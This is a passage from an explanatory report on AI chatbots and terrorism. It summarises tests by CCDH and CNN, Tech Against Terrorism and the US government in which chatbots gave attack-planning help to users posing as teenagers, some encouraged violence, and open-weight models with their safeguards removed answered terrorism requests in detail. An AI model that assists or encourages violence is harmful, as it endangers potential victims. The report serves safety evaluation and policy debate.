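The two vehicle bomb plans slightly support the sceptics' claim that existing methods remain attractive, but the scenario had already specified an IED, and the chatbots chose only the means of delivery. Chatbots also learn from text about past attacks, which probably inclines them towards familiar methods. The grid scenario named no weapon, but its plans are less useful here because their purpose was economic harm. Two of the four tests bear directly on the death toll, and both concern a weapon that terrorists have used for decades.

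### Chatbots that helped 13-year-olds

A few months earlier, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had tested a wider range of chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

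The chatbots gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases. Claude also discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine did so about 5 per cent of the time.

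Some of the assistance was trivial, so a high rate of assistance does not mean high uplift. ChatGPT offered maps of a school campus, which pupils at the school would hardly need, and Character.AI gave the address of a political party's headquarters. The seven results in which Character.AI encouraged violence may be more worrying, because encouragement could affect whether a teenager attacks at all, and search engines do not offer it. The choice of a teenage user was realistic, given how many terrorism suspects in the EU are minors.

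Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, and Google later told GAO much the same. Such replies are usually true. Companies replace their models faster than researchers can publish, so a published test nearly always describes products that most people have stopped using.

### Models with their safeguards removed

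The largest of the three tests comes from Tech Against Terrorism, the watchdog that produced the count of attacks linked to AI. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that the group tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a plotter might make, and that three in five models failed. In some prompts, the user said he was a terrorist who meant to cause mass harm.

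A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. If a test contained 300 requests on such subjects, a model that wrongly answered one in 100 on average would fail about 95 per cent of the time. This strict standard is reasonable because an attacker can ask as often as he likes, but it puts a model that wrongly answers one request in the same category as one that answers them all.

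| Test | Systems | What counted as a bad result | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, spring 2026 | 4 chatbots | A plan that investigators judged feasible | All 4 chatbots |
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | 10 chatbots | "Actionable assistance" | About 75% of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, reported October 2026 | More than 130 models | One complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 | About 60% of models |

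*Figures from GAO, Engadget and CBS News. The percentages in the last column measure different things.*

News reports differ on which models the failure rate describes. CBS News and Kitson's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026) apply it to the models tested. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, applies it only to models with their safeguards removed. Anadolu Ajansı was summarising the CBS report, so CBS's version is more likely to be right.

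Either way, the altered models seem to explain much of the result. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the original versions refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the altered ones answered them in detail. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before the change and about 3 after it. The share of models that fail therefore depends on how many altered ones the researchers include. If 78 of 130 models were altered and only those failed, the failure rate would be 60 per cent.

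So the 60 per cent is a poor guide to what happens when someone uses a popular chatbot. The finding is still important because people can make such changes to any model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. If they run the model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they ask, so it can't cut them off or report them to the police.

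An attacker who chose this route would usually get somewhat worse answers. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a model that never refuses may still be wrong. But the best models with public weights keep improving, and safeguards on commercial chatbots don't slow that improvement.

### Conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction

AI companies already restrict help with conventional attacks to some extent, since all four chatbots in the government tests had safeguards that reacted to the requests. OpenAI announced further limits on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT would start giving out less information about violence and weapons within a few weeks, and OpenAI planned to let it end conversations that fixate on violence.

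In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst argues that the AI companies still focus too much on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which dominate their risk reports, recent hiring for safety roles and research grants. Attacks with such weapons have been rare and not especially deadly. By Brobst's count, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 19 people (13 or 14 by most counts) and the 2001 anthrax letters killed five. Guns and ordinary explosives kill thousands every year.

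Brobst wants companies to give conventional weapons similar importance, hire specialists in them, and weigh how likely each threat is as well as how bad it could be. Brobst also wants companies to work with the police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, even when no single conversation breaks the rules. Brobst's most important recommendation is stronger safeguards around conventional weapons, especially for requests to translate technical manuals or design spare parts. Boko Haram's reported use of chatbots to maintain captured weapons suggests that this risk is real.

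Manuals and spare parts have many legitimate users, including soldiers, mechanics, translators and historians. A request to translate a page about cleaning a machine gun is therefore less often suspicious than a request to make a nerve agent. Stricter rules would turn away more innocent people for each attacker they stopped.

Weighing likelihood does not necessarily favour conventional weapons either. If AI raised the 2025 total of 5,582 terrorism deaths by 10 per cent, about 560 more people would die each year. AI would do as much expected harm by adding one in 1,800 to the annual chance of an epidemic that killed a million people. Nobody can confidently estimate such a small probability, so a company could accept Brobst's method and still give priority to biological weapons. The better argument for Brobst's position is that companies have already done a lot about biological weapons and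 less about conventional ones, so additional work on conventional weapons might achieve more. The government tests support that argument, because the safeguards against conventional attacks failed in all four cases.

Other terrorism scholars, who see little new in what AI offers attackers, worry about overestimating the threat. They argue that focusing on hypothetical AI-enabled attacks diverts money and attention from other counterterrorism work. They think AI-assisted cyberattacks by hostile states or criminals may be likelier and more damaging. They also fear that alarm can create more alarm and lead to bad decisions, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which governments justified partly by the danger that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles while officials were warning about such weapons and about cyberattacks.

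Brobst would agree with that last point, since the Breaking Defense article complains similarly about spectacular threats. Brobst and the scholars disagree on a narrower question, whether AI-assisted bombings and shootings are still hypothetical. Brobst treats Las Vegas, Tumbler Ridge and Boko Haram as early warnings. The scholars would ask what the attackers could have done without AI, which no one has established in any of those cases. GAO found that the information was not new, which fits the scholars' view, though its finding about speed fits Brobst's.

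The warning about diverted resources applies more to governments than to AI companies. A police force that assigns officers to read chatbot logs has fewer to guard events, but if OpenAI or Google had spent less on safeguards, the money would not have gone to bollards on Bourbon Street. Companies also have their own reason to fund safeguards, because Brobst warns that a major attack planned with AI could lead to heavy-handed regulation. Politicians are already looking at the issue. Mascaro reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the government tests, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and told reporters that one of its first hearings would be about the risks of AI.
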